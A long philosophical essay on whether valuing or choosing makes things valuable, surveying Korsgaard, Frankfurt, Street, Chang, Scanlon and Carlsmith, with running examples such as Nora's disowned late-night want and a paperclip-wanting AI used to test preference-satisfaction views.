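Other critics accept that choosing confers value but reject step 4. Langton asks why the source of value must itself be valuable. People who paint things blue needn't be blue, and chicken manure can produce good roses. Ridge imagines someone who thinks that things are good only because people are inclined towards them, but also that inclinations are bad. This position is consistent, and Kant himself wrote that every rational being must wish to be free of inclinations. The American legal philosopher Donald Regan, another critic of Korsgaard, thinks that many things in his life are important in a small way. But in *The Value of Rational Nature* (2002), he writes that he looks for some deep worth of his own that makes them so and does "not find it".

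In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), Korsgaard answers that she no longer needs the general principle that a source of value must be valuable. She says that to value a person just is to treat that person's interests and choices as worth serving. If you treat your interests as worth pursuing simply because they are yours, you already value yourself. This is a clear improvement, but it shows only that people who pursue their interests in this way value themselves, not that they are right to do so. Korsgaard would deny that there is a gap between the two. According to Stern, she accepts that someone describing people from the outside can say only that they find themselves valuable. She thinks that value, like colour, is visible only from the inside. This may satisfy a reader who shares her rejection of realism, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts step 2.

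In *The Constitution of Value*, McGinn raises another problem for the view that things have value only because someone values them. If the valuing itself has no value, he finds it hard to see how it could confer any. If it does have value, someone must value the valuing, and then value that, without end. He concludes that some things, such as pleasure, are valuable whether or not anyone values them. But this regress begins only if whatever confers value must have value, an assumption that Langton's example of the roses gives reason to doubt. Defenders of the view can therefore use Langton's objection to answer McGinn, even though it undermines Korsgaard's step 4.

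In *Value without regress*, Timmermann (2006) denies that Kant used the argument. On his reading, the relevant passage of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* merely surveys candidates for an end that everyone must respect. He adds that Kant "wisely" did not hold that conferring value on things is what makes people special. If this reading is correct, Korsgaard must defend the argument without Kant's authority, though the argument itself isn't refuted.

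### Can people confer value on themselves?

Ridge also thinks that Korsgaard's conclusion conflicts with her premises. Korsgaard rejects realism because she denies that anything is valuable unless someone values it, but then she seems to conclude that humanity is valuable unconditionally. She came to accept that humanity has value only because we confer it on ourselves. Langton thought this sounded paradoxical, since our value would then both depend on something and depend on nothing.

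Langton resolved the paradox. Having three legs involves a relation between a thing and its parts, but it is still intrinsic, because a thing could have three legs even if nothing else existed. Similarly, the value a person confers on herself depends on something she does but not on anything outside her, so it can be intrinsic without being unconditional. However, it remains subjective, because it exists only as long as she confers it.

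Erkan's article, published in the journal *Dialogue* in September 2025, uses this amendment to defend Korsgaard. People who act for a reason are committed to treating it as a reason in similar circumstances. They also depend on relationships and social roles in which others recognise their reasons. Erkan argues that values become objective as agents come to share them in this way.

That explains how a community can have stable values, but not why those values are correct. Langton had already noted that general agreement only moves the problem back a stage. If I love something because it is good, and it is good because we all love it, its goodness still depends on our loving it. Erkan also grants that our capacities for autonomous choice have "inherent status-value". This is close to what step 4 was meant to prove, and critics who rejected that step have no reason to accept it.

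Stern thinks Korsgaard does better with a version of the argument based on what she calls practical identities. These are the descriptions under which people value themselves, such as being a parent or a Quaker. A father has reason to buy his daughter a toy because he values being her father. Korsgaard thinks fatherhood matters because people need some such identity to have reasons to live by, not because it matters in itself. So a father who values being a father must also value himself as a being who acts for reasons. Stern finds this version persuasive if one already accepts Korsgaard's case against realism.

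But it's an odd explanation of why being a father matters. Most fathers would say that it matters because of the child, not because it gives them reasons. Stern himself notes that a loving son may see no need to justify being one by anything more basic. If someone suggests that he become a ruthless city trader and stop visiting his sick mother, he has no reason to take the suggestion seriously unless it appeals to something he already cares about. In *Valuing humanity* (2019), Stern and Daniel Watts also worry that if nothing can matter to us unless we value our humanity, then the meaning of our lives seems to depend on our humanity alone. They argue that something can be valuable for its own sake without being the only thing that the meaning of our lives depends on, as teaching can be for a teacher.

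### Caring and the practical standpoint

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that caring about something makes it important to the person who cares. Caring, in his sense, lasts longer than a passing want and leaves people open to loss if the thing they care about comes to harm. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he wrote that his children had the value they did for him because he loved them, and that his love did not come from noticing some value in them.

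Frankfurt's account fits love better than Korsgaard's does, and it doesn't require a father to value his own rational nature first. It is also more modest, because Frankfurt was explaining what makes a thing important to someone, not what makes it good. He could therefore grant that counting grass is important to the grass-counter and to nobody else.

Frankfurt also left some room to criticize what people care about. He considered a person who cares about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. Frankfurt thought this person was right to believe that avoiding the cracks was important to him, because caring about it had made it so. The person's mistake was making it important when it wasn't worth caring about. Frankfurt's reason was that having this concern isn't important to the person. He therefore judged the concern by its place among the person's other concerns, without appealing to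 values that exist independently of them.

Another American philosopher, Sharon Street, makes this kind of test central in *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008). She argues that a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true for that person if it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. Suppose Nora values getting rich only because she thinks it will win her father's respect, but her father despises money. Given the facts and her other values, she has no reason to get rich. On Street's view, then, whether something is valuable for a person depends on what follows from their values as a whole, so valuing it isn't enough to make it valuable.

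Street agrees with Korsgaard that nothing would be valuable if there were no valuers, but she doesn't think valuing something commits people to valuing humanity. Korsgaard asks why we should have any practical identity at all. Street replies that if we set aside all our values to ask this, we have no standard left for answering it. It's like asking whether a building is taller without saying what it is taller than. Her view therefore avoids step 4, but she can't guarantee that everyone has reason to be decent, since a person's values may be coherent but monstrous.

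### Can a decision justify itself?

If valuing or choosing creates reasons, people may be able to justify anything by deciding to do it. Suppose Nora's cousin asks for her savings, which he will gamble away. She has strong reasons to refuse and none to agree, but she decides to give him the money. If her decision creates a reason, she now has some reason to do so, and if that reason is strong enough, she ought to. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping.

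Michael Bratman made the objection in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), as did John Broome in *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001). Both think that decisions make a difference. For Bratman, a decision settles a question so that we can plan around it. Broome holds that if Nora intends to give her cousin the money, and must go to the bank to do so, rationality requires her either to go or to give up the intention. It doesn't follow that she has a reason to go, because she can satisfy the requirement just as well by changing her mind, which is what she should do.

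Korsgaard has a partial answer, since she holds that only rational choices confer value, and Nora's decision is hardly rational. But this answer depends on what makes a choice rational. If a choice is rational because it responds to the merits of the options, those merits seem to exist before anyone chooses. It might instead be rational because Nora reflected on it and endorsed it, but she might reflect badly and endorse a foolish choice. Kant's requirement that people choose only on principles everyone could adopt rules out some wicked choices, but probably few that are merely foolish.

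Frankfurt's view has a similar problem, because someone who cares about the cracks in the pavement gives himself a reason to avoid them by caring. Frankfurt can criticise the caring but not the reason it produces. But he didn't think people could start caring about something simply by deciding to, so his view doesn't let Nora create a reason on the spot. Street does better with single decisions, since Nora's other values count heavily against giving away her savings. If all her values were equally reckless, however, Street would have to say that her decision was justified for her.

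Ruth Chang, who defended felt attractions as reasons, gives the most direct answer. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she argues that we can create reasons by committing ourselves to something, but only when our other reasons don't settle what to do. For example, someone choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy may judge that neither is better. Yet the two may not be equally good, because then a slightly higher salary in law would make it the better choice, and often it wouldn't. Chang calls such options "on a par". In that case, the person can commit herself to philosophy and so give herself a reason to pursue it that she didn't have before.

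This restriction answers the bootstrapping objection. Giving money to a gambler isn't on a par with keeping it, so Nora can't make giving the right choice by committing to it. Commitment adds reasons only among options that are already worth choosing. But this means Chang can't say that all value comes from valuing, because which options are on a par depends on merits they have before anyone commits.

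One might still doubt that commitment creates a reason even then. Perhaps the philosopher has simply picked one of two good careers and sticks with it because changing course is hard. In a case Broome discusses, God has commanded Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham finds that neither obeying nor refusing is better. He sets out to obey but turns back at the foot of the mountain. Had he stayed at home, he would also have spared Isaac, without damaging the boy's trust in him. Each decision seems permissible when he makes it, but together they lead to a worse result than staying at home. If setting out gave him a reason to continue, that would explain what is wrong with turning back. But Broome denies that intentions are reasons, and it's hard to believe that setting out counts in favour of Abraham killing his son. Commitment more plausibly creates reasons in careers and friendships,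 where people build something over time that a change of heart would destroy.

### When the valuing stops

In 1791 a young Austrian student of Kant's philosophy, Maria von Herbert, wrote to him after a love affair ended. Langton quotes her letters at length. In the second, Maria wrote that nothing attracted her any more and that she felt a vast emptiness inside and all around her. She wondered whether her life was worth continuing.

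Langton thinks it would plainly be good for Maria to be happy, even though she no longer values happiness. If happiness is good only because people choose it, as Korsgaard argued, it loses its value for Maria once she stops choosing it. And if Maria's own value depends on her valuing herself, it disappears too, when she most needs someone to recognise it. Erkan accepts a similar consequence, that there would be no values in a society where nobody valued anything.

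Korsgaard's later work suggests a much more believable answer. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she distinguishes between what is good for a creature and what a rational being treats as worth pursuing. Freedom from suffering is good for Maria because of the kind of animal she is, whether or not she can bring herself to pursue it. But this answer moves the source of a person's good from her choices to her nature as a living creature.

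Frankfurt and Street could point out that Maria hasn't stopped caring altogether. She calls her emptiness intolerable and begs Kant for something that would remove it, so she has a reason, from her own standpoint, to seek help. But someone so apathetic that she no longer minded her apathy would have no such reason. It is hard to accept that her recovery wouldn't matter, and this is strong evidence that at least some of what is good for people doesn't depend on their valuing it.

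Ordinary changes of heart are less troubling. Suppose the grass-counter loses interest in counting. Frankfurt can say that counting was important to the man and no longer is, and that he needn't have made a mistake, just as people who fall out of love needn't have been wrong to love. On Street's view, he was mistaken only if his earlier values, together with the facts, already gave him reason to stop. If his values have changed, counting was worth doing for him then and isn't now. A realist will say that the worth of counting hasn't changed, so if he has reversed his opinion of it, he was wrong either before or after.

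Chang holds that abandoning a commitment removes the reason it created but doesn't change the merits of the options. Someone who leaves philosophy for law needn't conclude that philosophy was never worth doing. But if people can cancel these reasons whenever they like, it is hard to see how the reasons could bind them. Korsgaard answers that we can't drop a project merely because we don't feel like continuing. Someone who has committed herself to writing a book must keep to her schedule even on dull mornings, and can give the book up only if she changes her mind about whether it is worth writing.

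That seems right about books, but it raises a difficulty for Korsgaard. If a book is worth writing only because its author chose to write it, it is unclear what the author is reconsidering when she asks whether it is worth the effort. She might be asking how it fits with other things she values, which is Street's answer. But she might also be asking whether the book is any good, and she can't settle that by choosing to write it.

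If the grass-counter gives up counting, he might say that he loved it but has had enough. His neighbours would then have no reason to tell him that he was wrong to love it. Or he might say that he has wasted twenty years on something that never mattered. He would then be treating his earlier devotion as a mistake, like an umpire's bad call. If valuing could make anything valuable, he would have to be wrong that counting never mattered.

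## Why should one person's preference matter to anyone else?

If the grass-counter remains devoted to counting, he may have a good reason to count even if his neighbours have no reason to drive him to distant parks when he asks. In *Preference and urgency* (1975), T. M. Scanlon considered a more sympathetic man, who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon thought that the man's willingness to eat badly doesn't make his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough food. If other people's reasons to help him matched the strength of his preferences, they should be at least as ready to help him build as to help him eat.

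Scanlon called the moral weight of such claims their urgency. A standard for judging urgency is subjective if it relies only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective if it relies on anything else. He thought people seem to use objective standards, but the reasons for doing so appear "inconclusive and possibly circular". The reasoning would be circular if, for example, someone said that food is more urgent than a monument because people need it, and then defined needs as whatever others have the strongest duty to provide.

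The example leaves open whether the man's preference gives other people some reason to help with the monument. James could say that it does, though Scanlon's verdict is awkward for James's view that obligations are proportional to desires. The example also doesn't show that others may stop the man from selling his food to buy stone, just as Rawls's argument doesn't show that they may stop the wine lover from spending his own money on wine. Others could use an objective standard to settle how much they owe the man and still let him decide how to use what he receives.

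People might give at least four reasons for satisfying someone else's preferences. Satisfaction might be good in itself, preferences might be evidence of what benefits people, satisfying them might be a way of respecting the person, and deferring to them might help people who disagree live together. These reasons have different implications for desires that people disown, such as Nora's desire to open the video feed at night.

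### Is satisfaction good in itself?

Perhaps a satisfied preference is a good thing, and everyone has some reason to bring about good things. This idea usually takes the form of a theory of welfare. Its basic claim, in Skow's *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (2009), is that getting what one wants makes one's life go better. Part of the appeal, according to Michael Philips's *Preference Satisfaction and the Good* (2001), is that everyone wants their own preferences satisfied, whereas attempts to rank truth, beauty, friendship and happiness against one another seem hopeless.

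But people want many things that have little to do with their own lives. In *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), Scanlon imagines wanting a distant star to contain certain elements. If it does, his life doesn't seem any better, though it might if he were an astronomer who had devoted his career to a theory about the star. Some philosophers respond by counting only informed desires, which rest on a full understanding of what the person wants. That would exclude some idle wishes, but not ones like Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery. Scanlon points out that learning more about someone he admired from afar might strengthen his desire for her to succeed.

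It is also unclear how to add up satisfactions. Philips compares a gardener who has few preferences and satisfies most of them with a city professional who has many more and satisfies a smaller proportion. Suppose the gardener satisfies 18 out of 20 and the professional 120 out of 200. The gardener has the better ratio, 90% to 60%, but the professional has the larger surplus of satisfactions over frustrations, 40 to 16. Philips says the theory gives no idea which life is better. If the surplus is what matters, we could improve people's lives by giving them many new wants that are easy to satisfy.

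Scanlon can explain why satisfying a preference often seems to matter. He thinks people's lives go better when they succeed in their main aims, such as a career or being a good parent, provided these aims are worth pursuing. If building the monument is such an aim, the benefit to the man depends partly on whether the monument is worth building, so satisfying a preference isn't good by itself.

If satisfying a preference were good in itself, Nora's want to open the feed would count like any other. A friend deciding whether to hide her phone would only have to compare how much she wants the feed with how much she wants to sleep. As with James's principle, her disowning the want would make no difference, which is hard to accept. A defender could exclude disowned wants, but would have to explain why satisfying them isn't good. The explanation can't be that nothing is satisfied, since Nora gets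 what she wants when she opens the feed.

### Preferences as evidence

When a government is deciding whether to build a bridge, economists may estimate how much people would pay for it and treat the total as a measure of the benefit. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) accept that welfare isn't the same as satisfied preferences. People sometimes prefer things for unselfish reasons, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. But economists can still use preferences as evidence of welfare, much as a doctor uses a high temperature as evidence of infection. According to Hausman and McPherson, the evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them.

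*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* supports the stronger claim that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, but the evidence view handles Scanlon's example better. The man wants the monument for his god's sake, so his preference is weak evidence that the monument would be good for him. We have much better evidence that he would benefit from food.

One worry is that we can't tell whether people are good judges of their interests without some idea of what those interests are. And if we know what is good for them, we have less need to consult their preferences. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that the appeal to evidence doesn't yet fully solve the problem. I think the appeal can work in ordinary cases, because we don't need a complete theory of welfare to see that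 someone who misreads a medicine label is likely to choose badly. But it gives little support to deferring to preferences in general, since people often don't meet the two conditions.

Philips mentions severely depressed people who may want above all to stay in bed and be left alone. Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law*, discusses a more extreme case, the clerk in Herman Melville's story *Bartleby*. He answers every request with "I would prefer not to", never explains himself, and eventually refuses food in prison and dies. She concludes that he would probably have been better off if his preferences had not been satisfied. Hausman and McPherson could agree, because a man who starves himself for no apparent reason is probably not a good judge of his own interests.

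On the evidence view, Nora gives other people a reason to discount her want when she disowns it, because she is telling them that what she reaches for at midnight is a poor guide to what is good for her. But such testimony can also be wrong. Someone whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful may disown a desire to dance, even though dancing would do her a lot of good. A friend who cared only about her welfare would have to judge whether the desire or the disowning was the better evidence.

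### Respecting the person

Some reasons to help people don't seem to depend on their welfare. Scanlon imagines that he has good reason to become an artist or a labour organiser, even though it would leave him worse off overall, and that he can't do so without help from friends or family. He thinks that they may have reason to help him. A plausible explanation is that they respect him as someone entitled to decide how to live. Scanlon notes that the philosopher Stephen Darwall considered a similar case, in which concern for a person's own sake may conflict with "respect and concern for her as an autonomous agent".

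However, respect usually gives people a stronger reason to leave one another alone than to help. The monument builder's neighbours would wrong him by knocking down his monument, but they could refuse to carry stones for it without disrespecting him. Scanlon says that whether people have reason to help may depend on whether they are friends, lovers, parents or other relatives. His examples involve careers that the person has good reason to pursue, so they don't show that friends should help with a career that isn't worth pursuing.

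Respect also seems to apply to what people do with their lives, rather than to everything they would like to happen. Scanlon imagines working to save Venice from collapse when a wealthy benefactor saves the city and says he did it for Scanlon. That would be odd, because the reasons to save Venice have nothing to do with Scanlon. It would make more sense for the benefactor to support Scanlon's campaign. If Scanlon merely hoped Venice would survive, there would be no campaign to support, and it is hard to see how respect for him could give anyone a reason to save the city.

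On this view, Nora's friends owe respect to her, not to each of her wants. If she gives a friend her phone at ten and asks him to keep it until morning, he respects her by keeping it. If he takes it from her bag because he has heard her complain about the feed, he doesn't respect her, even if he is right that she would be better off without it. The case is harder if she gives him the phone at ten and demands it back at midnight, because both requests are hers and he can't respect her simply by doing as she asks.

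### Living with disagreement

The monument builder and his neighbours may never agree about whether his god exists, but they can still agree that everyone may build what they like on their own land. This rule lets them defer to one another's preferences without settling what is good. Philips says this deference suits our democratic impulses, because it counts everyone's preferences equally and leaves no room for snobbery or paternalistic rule. In an essay on benevolence, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds that even agents with very different preferences often have an interest in peace, trade and finding institutions they can all accept.

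But people who disagree could adopt an objective standard instead of agreeing to satisfy one another's preferences. For example, they could give each person a fair share of income and liberty, and leave everyone free to use their share. An atheist would have good reason to prefer this to a rule that made neighbours help one another more the stronger their desires were. Under that rule, he would owe the builder more as the builder became more devout, and everyone would have an incentive to exaggerate their desires. So disagreement gives people a good reason to let others run their own lives, but a much weaker reason to help with their projects.

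Lewinsohn-Zamir also thinks the antipaternalist appeal of preference theories is misleading. A plausible version has to set aside some actual preferences, such as those that rest on misinformation, which already involves a good deal of interference. If the point of deferring to people is to gain their cooperation, it is unclear why anyone should defer to those who have nothing to offer. Carlsmith accepts that cooperation supports a lot of deference, but he thinks basing all of morality on it gives the wrong answers about the powerless.

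Arrangements between people who disagree have to rely mostly on what others can observe. A shopkeeper can't be expected to find out which customers wish they didn't want the cigarettes they buy. If we defer to people's preferences so that we can live together, a preference that someone disowns only in private counts like any other. Disowning it publicly can make a difference. If Nora asks her phone company to block the feed after eleven, the company can follow her instructions without judging whether the feed is bad for her.

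### The cruise and the better future

Carlsmith thinks that anyone who wants to help others faces a dilemma. He imagines someone who can either give him a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity will one day create a utopia he will never see. He would much prefer the better chance of utopia. If the helper sent him on the cruise for his own good, he would be extremely annoyed.

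This case isn't a clean test, because a better chance of utopia would also benefit huge numbers of other people, so the helper would have a strong reason to choose it whatever Carlsmith wanted. Carlsmith's other case avoids this problem. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. A helper can give them five units of pleasure each, or give Sally nine and Bob none. If the helper thinks that welfare consists in pleasure, he will give them five each, since ten units in total are better than nine. But Bob and Sally both want Sally to have the nine, and would still want this after ideal reflection, so only the helper prefers the equal split.

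Carlsmith concludes that helpers who promote anything other than what people want, all things considered, are to some extent imposing their own will. He means what people would want overall on idealised reflection, including what they want for others. He thinks the problem is worse for subjectivists. A realist can say that the helper is promoting what is objectively good for the people being helped, though this may still be paternalistic. On the kind of subjectivism Carlsmith has in mind, no fact independent of people's attitudes settles what is good for anyone, so the helper has to rely on his own attitudes. He is like a grandmother who gives her grandson a guide to wildflowers because she wants him to have one, although he would much rather have an Xbox.

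"Imposing" seems too strong a word here, since Billy can ignore the guide and Carlsmith accepts that recipients may prefer such gifts to nothing. It fits another of Carlsmith's examples much better. Some people have told him that, knock-on effects aside, they would be morally obliged to trap him in an experience machine, a device that would give him pleasant experiences, even though he adamantly refuses. That would override his will, whereas the wrong present merely fails to give Billy what he wants.

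The case of Bob and Sally is more persuasive, but it may show only that people can give up their own benefits. If Bob wants Sally to have his share, respect for Bob is a good reason to let her have it. This doesn't mean that his preferences about other people's shares should count. Suppose a helper can give a treat to either Sally or Tom, who want it equally. Three of Sally's friends also want her to have it, while Tom has no friends. If all these preferences have equal weight, Sally wins by four to one. Tom could reasonably complain that his unpopularity is no reason to give the treat to someone else.

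### The agent that wants only paperclips

Helpers could avoid imposing their will by giving everyone exactly what they want, all things considered. Carlsmith objects by imagining Clippy, an AI system that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and would still want this after any amount of reflection. A helper serving Clippy on Clippy's own terms would have to make paperclips.

Carlsmith is more willing to satisfy others' preferences than many people would be. He imagines a man who desperately wants someone to add a tennis ball to a faraway box so that it contains an even number of balls. The man will never find out whether anyone does, but Carlsmith would happily add the ball. He would also make some paperclips for a Clippy that lay awake at night hoping for more of them. It doesn't worry him much that the objects of these preferences seem worthless, at least when satisfying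 them takes little effort.

Carlsmith is also not very worried by puzzles about preferences that refer to themselves. The philosopher Ben Bradley discusses a man who wants his life to go badly. Suppose this is all he wants, and that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. If his life goes badly, he gets what he wants, so it goes well. But if it goes well, he doesn't get what he wants, so it goes badly. Carlsmith compares this to the paradox of the sentence "This sentence is false." He thinks such puzzles arise from self-reference in general, so they aren't a special reason to reject a theory of welfare.

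A more serious problem is deciding whose preferences count. Carlsmith loses sympathy for Clippy when he imagines it without consciousness or emotion, as a mobile factory whose software turns raw materials into paperclips. But if preferences are what matter, it is unclear why they should matter only in conscious beings. And if something has a preference whenever we can predict its behavior by attributing one to it, we may have to satisfy the preferences of thermostats, corporations and forest fires. One could avoid this by adopting Heathwood's distinction between genuine attraction and mere dispositions to act, and counting only genuine attraction. Carlsmith suggests that there may be a principled connection between consciousness and the preferences we care about. But anyone who relies on that connection has given up the idea that preferences matter just because agents have them.

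The preferences of agents who don't exist yet raise another problem. Creating Clippy so that it can make paperclips might not be kind to it. If the materials needed to build Clippy would make more paperclips than Clippy ever could, Clippy itself would prefer that nobody built it. Carlsmith is inclined to consider the interests of possible people, but if their preferences count even when they never exist, so do those of infinitely many possible agents with every possible ranking of worlds. Satisfying them all seems hopeless. A helper could avoid this by considering only agents who actually exist, but Carlsmith notes that such views face familiar problems in comparing worlds with different numbers of people.

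In his strongest objection, a large number of sadists across the universe all want someone to suffer in a patch of desert they will never see. If the victim's preference not to suffer has a weight of 1,000 and each sadist's preference has a weight of 1, then 1,001 sadists outweigh the victim. A helper who simply adds up preferences must torture the victim. The helper could refuse to count sadistic preferences, but he would then be deciding which preferences deserve to count, which is what he was trying to avoid.

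Carlsmith compares this with a case in which many Clippys want to turn the same patch of desert into paperclips and one conservationist wants to leave it as sand. The number and strength of the preferences can be the same in both conflicts. Yet it seems far worse to torture someone than to disappoint the conservationist. The difference must come from what the preferences are about, or from what satisfying them would do to someone.

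### Which side Carlsmith takes

Carlsmith thinks it is better for helpers to impose their will to some extent than to serve every preference. He compares them to Johnny Appleseed, an American famous for planting apple trees, who in Carlsmith's telling offers apple trees even to farmers who would rather have cherry trees. Carlsmith thinks helpers should accept that their own ideas about what makes lives good affect what they offer. His main reason is that serving every preference would make them sacrifice too much. If enough agents in distant star systems wanted paperclips, a helper devoted to satisfying preferences would have to build paperclip factories instead of saving lives or preventing suffering. If a machine kept producing AI systems with randomly chosen goals, such a helper would have to spend their life serving those goals.

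This doesn't mean helpers may force things on people. Carlsmith says that if some agents don't want what a helper offers, the helper should focus more on those who do. He also thinks helpers should lean strongly towards giving Billy the Xbox, and that cooperation gives them further reasons to accommodate agents like Clippy. He calls his view a best guess, and part of him still hopes realists are right that there are objective facts about what is good.

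His choice seems right, and subjectivists give up less by accepting it than he suggests. On their view, a helper who devotes himself to satisfying everyone's preferences is also acting on his own attitudes, since nothing else requires him to care about preferences as such. If he served Clippy, he would therefore still be relying on his own will, which would be to give others whatever they wanted. He can reject that policy and still have good reasons to listen to people, because they often know what is good for them and are entitled to run their own lives.

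The dilemma also concerns preferences that would survive reflection, and Nora's want to open the feed may not be one of them. If she would still prefer sleep after thinking it over, a friend who keeps her phone at her request is helping her do what she wants, all things considered. He isn't imposing his will in Carlsmith's sense, even if she badly wants the phone at midnight. But if she had never complained about the feed, and he took her phone because he guessed that she would reject the want on reflection, he could be wrong. He would then be imposing his will on her while believing he was carrying out hers.

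## Does a want still count when the person disowns it?

A friend who keeps Nora's phone overnight sides with her wish not to want the feed over her desire to open it. If wants count because people have them, it isn't obvious why the wish should take priority, since she has both desires.

### The unwilling addict

The best-known answer comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always gives in. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain. He also has a desire about these two desires. He wants the second one to move him to act.

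Like Nora's wish, this is a higher-order desire. Frankfurt called it second-order, because it is about ordinary, first-order desires. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but have no wish to take it. The unwilling addict, by contrast, wants his desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt called this kind of second-order desire a volition.

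Frankfurt contrasted this man with another addict, whom he called a wanton. The wanton may also feel pulled both ways, but he doesn't care which desire wins, so he can't be defeated by his craving as the unwilling addict can. Frankfurt thought that when the unwilling addict sides with one desire, he makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the other. That is why he can sensibly say that he takes the drug against his will, although the craving is literally his. A third addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive it if it faded.

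All three have the same craving. If only the strength of a want mattered, someone with a supply of the drug would have equal reason to give it to each of them. But it seems worse to give it to the man who is fighting the craving. Scanlon observes that this man lacks inner freedom, which is bad from his own point of view.

Frankfurt's essay was about free will, but he later applied similar ideas to reasons. Reitsma's *How a Modern-Day Hume Can Reject a Desire Categorically* discusses Frankfurt's verdict on a loving mother who is bathing her baby and feels a sudden impulse to drown him. Frankfurt thought it preposterous that the impulse gives her even a very weak reason to drown him, and thought she should treat it as an "outlaw".

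This is surprising from Frankfurt, because he thinks people's reasons come from what they want and care about. Reitsma suggests that Frankfurt can reconcile these views, because people care about personal ideals, and some ideals include rules about which desires to ignore. The mother's ideal of being a good parent could exclude the impulse altogether, and the ideal has authority over her because she cares about it.

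An excluded desire differs from one that other reasons merely outweigh. If the addict's concern for his health and family only outweighs his craving, the craving would give him a reason to take the drug once the drug no longer threatened them, whereas an excluded craving still wouldn't.

### Only another desire?

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised the most influential objection to Frankfurt's theory. A second-order volition is itself a desire, so it is just one more desire in the conflict. Suppose the addict's craving has a strength of 10, his desire to refrain has a strength of 6, and his wish to be moved by that desire to refrain has a strength of 3. The craving wins by 10 to 9. If the wish had a strength of 5, the craving would lose, but only because the desires against it were stronger in total. Their combined strength doesn't explain why a desire about desires should have special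 authority.

Appealing to a third-order desire doesn't help, because the same question arises about that desire. Frankfurt had foreseen this regress, and said that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, there is no further question about whether he wants to want it. Watson thought this was arbitrary, since it amounted to refusing to consider any higher-order desires.

Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces Frankfurt's replies. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been obscure, and he compared such commitment to checking a sum. Someone can always add up a column of figures again, but if she keeps getting the same answer and has no reason to expect a different one, it isn't arbitrary to stop. Similarly, a person can stop evaluating his desires when he finds no remaining conflict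 or doubt, and can then identify with one of them wholeheartedly. In 1992 Frankfurt added that this requires only that the person be satisfied, meaning that he has no tendency to change his condition. Satisfaction isn't a further desire, so the regress doesn't start again.

This reply stops the regress, but it doesn't give the higher-order desire any authority. We can reasonably stop checking a sum because it has a correct answer, and getting the same result each time is evidence that we have found it. If there were a correct answer about whether to take the drug, that answer would explain why one desire should prevail, whatever its order. If there isn't one, freedom from doubt proves little, since it can come from exhaustion or thorough indoctrination. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt also came to hold that identifying with a desire means accepting it, and people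 can accept desires they don't approve of.

The philosopher David Velleman worried that disowning a desire can be harmful in itself. His example was Sigmund Freud's patient known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thought the Rat Man became ill from trying to cut himself off from his hatred, and that Frankfurt was recommending the same thing as a cure. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, whereas someone can reject a desire while fully aware of it. That is a fair reply, but Peeters is right to add that the rejected desire still belongs to the person.

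### Wanting and valuing

Watson thought the important contrast was between wanting and valuing. In his account, a person's values are the principles and ends that they would say, when calm and honest with themselves, define a good and defensible life. Wants can come from other sources, such as hunger, anger or upbringing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees nothing good about doing so. More often, people value what they want, but want it more strongly than its value to them justifies.

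On this view, people deciding what to do usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth taking, not which of their desires they want to prevail. If the addict decides that staying sober is best, his reasons for thinking so are also reasons to want his desire for sobriety to prevail. His second-order volition results from that judgement, which is the source of whatever authority the volition has.

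Watson also argued that when a person sees nothing good in what they want, any distress from leaving the want unsatisfied is a reason to get rid of it, and satisfying it is only one way to do so. Tranquillisers or a cold shower might work just as well. For someone who only wants to quieten a drug craving, taking the drug has no advantage over a pill that would make the craving disappear.

The American philosopher David Lewis tried to explain valuing in terms of desire alone. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He thought valuing must be a kind of desire, since what people value tends to move them. But it couldn't be simple desire, because an addict may want his high and hate himself for wanting it. Lewis concluded that to value something is to desire to desire it. The addict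 may not desire sobriety, but he wants to desire it, so he values sobriety and not the high.

Lewis's proposal that valuing is desiring to desire is elegant, and it doesn't require people to have elaborate views about the good life. But Frankfurt's doctor desires to desire the drug and doesn't value it. A defender of Lewis can reply that the person must want the desire for its own sake, not as a means to something else, such as understanding his patients. Defining valuing as a third-order desire would be worse, because on Lewis's definition a third-order desire is a desire to value something, and people often wish they valued things, such as opera, that they don't.

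Watson's objection is less serious for Lewis's theory than for Frankfurt's, because Lewis doesn't treat a person's present second-order desires as final. He ultimately appeals to what we would value under ideal conditions. On his theory, someone who disowns a want doesn't value its object, but may still be making a mistake.

A person's judgment about what is best doesn't always show which desires she has disowned. In a 1987 paper, Watson conceded that people sometimes do something wholeheartedly just because it is fun, even though they don't think it best. They aren't driven by an alien force, and they may have no regrets. Someone who stays at a party until three, knowing that she ought to have left at midnight, needn't have disowned her desire to stay.

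### When the disowned want is the better one

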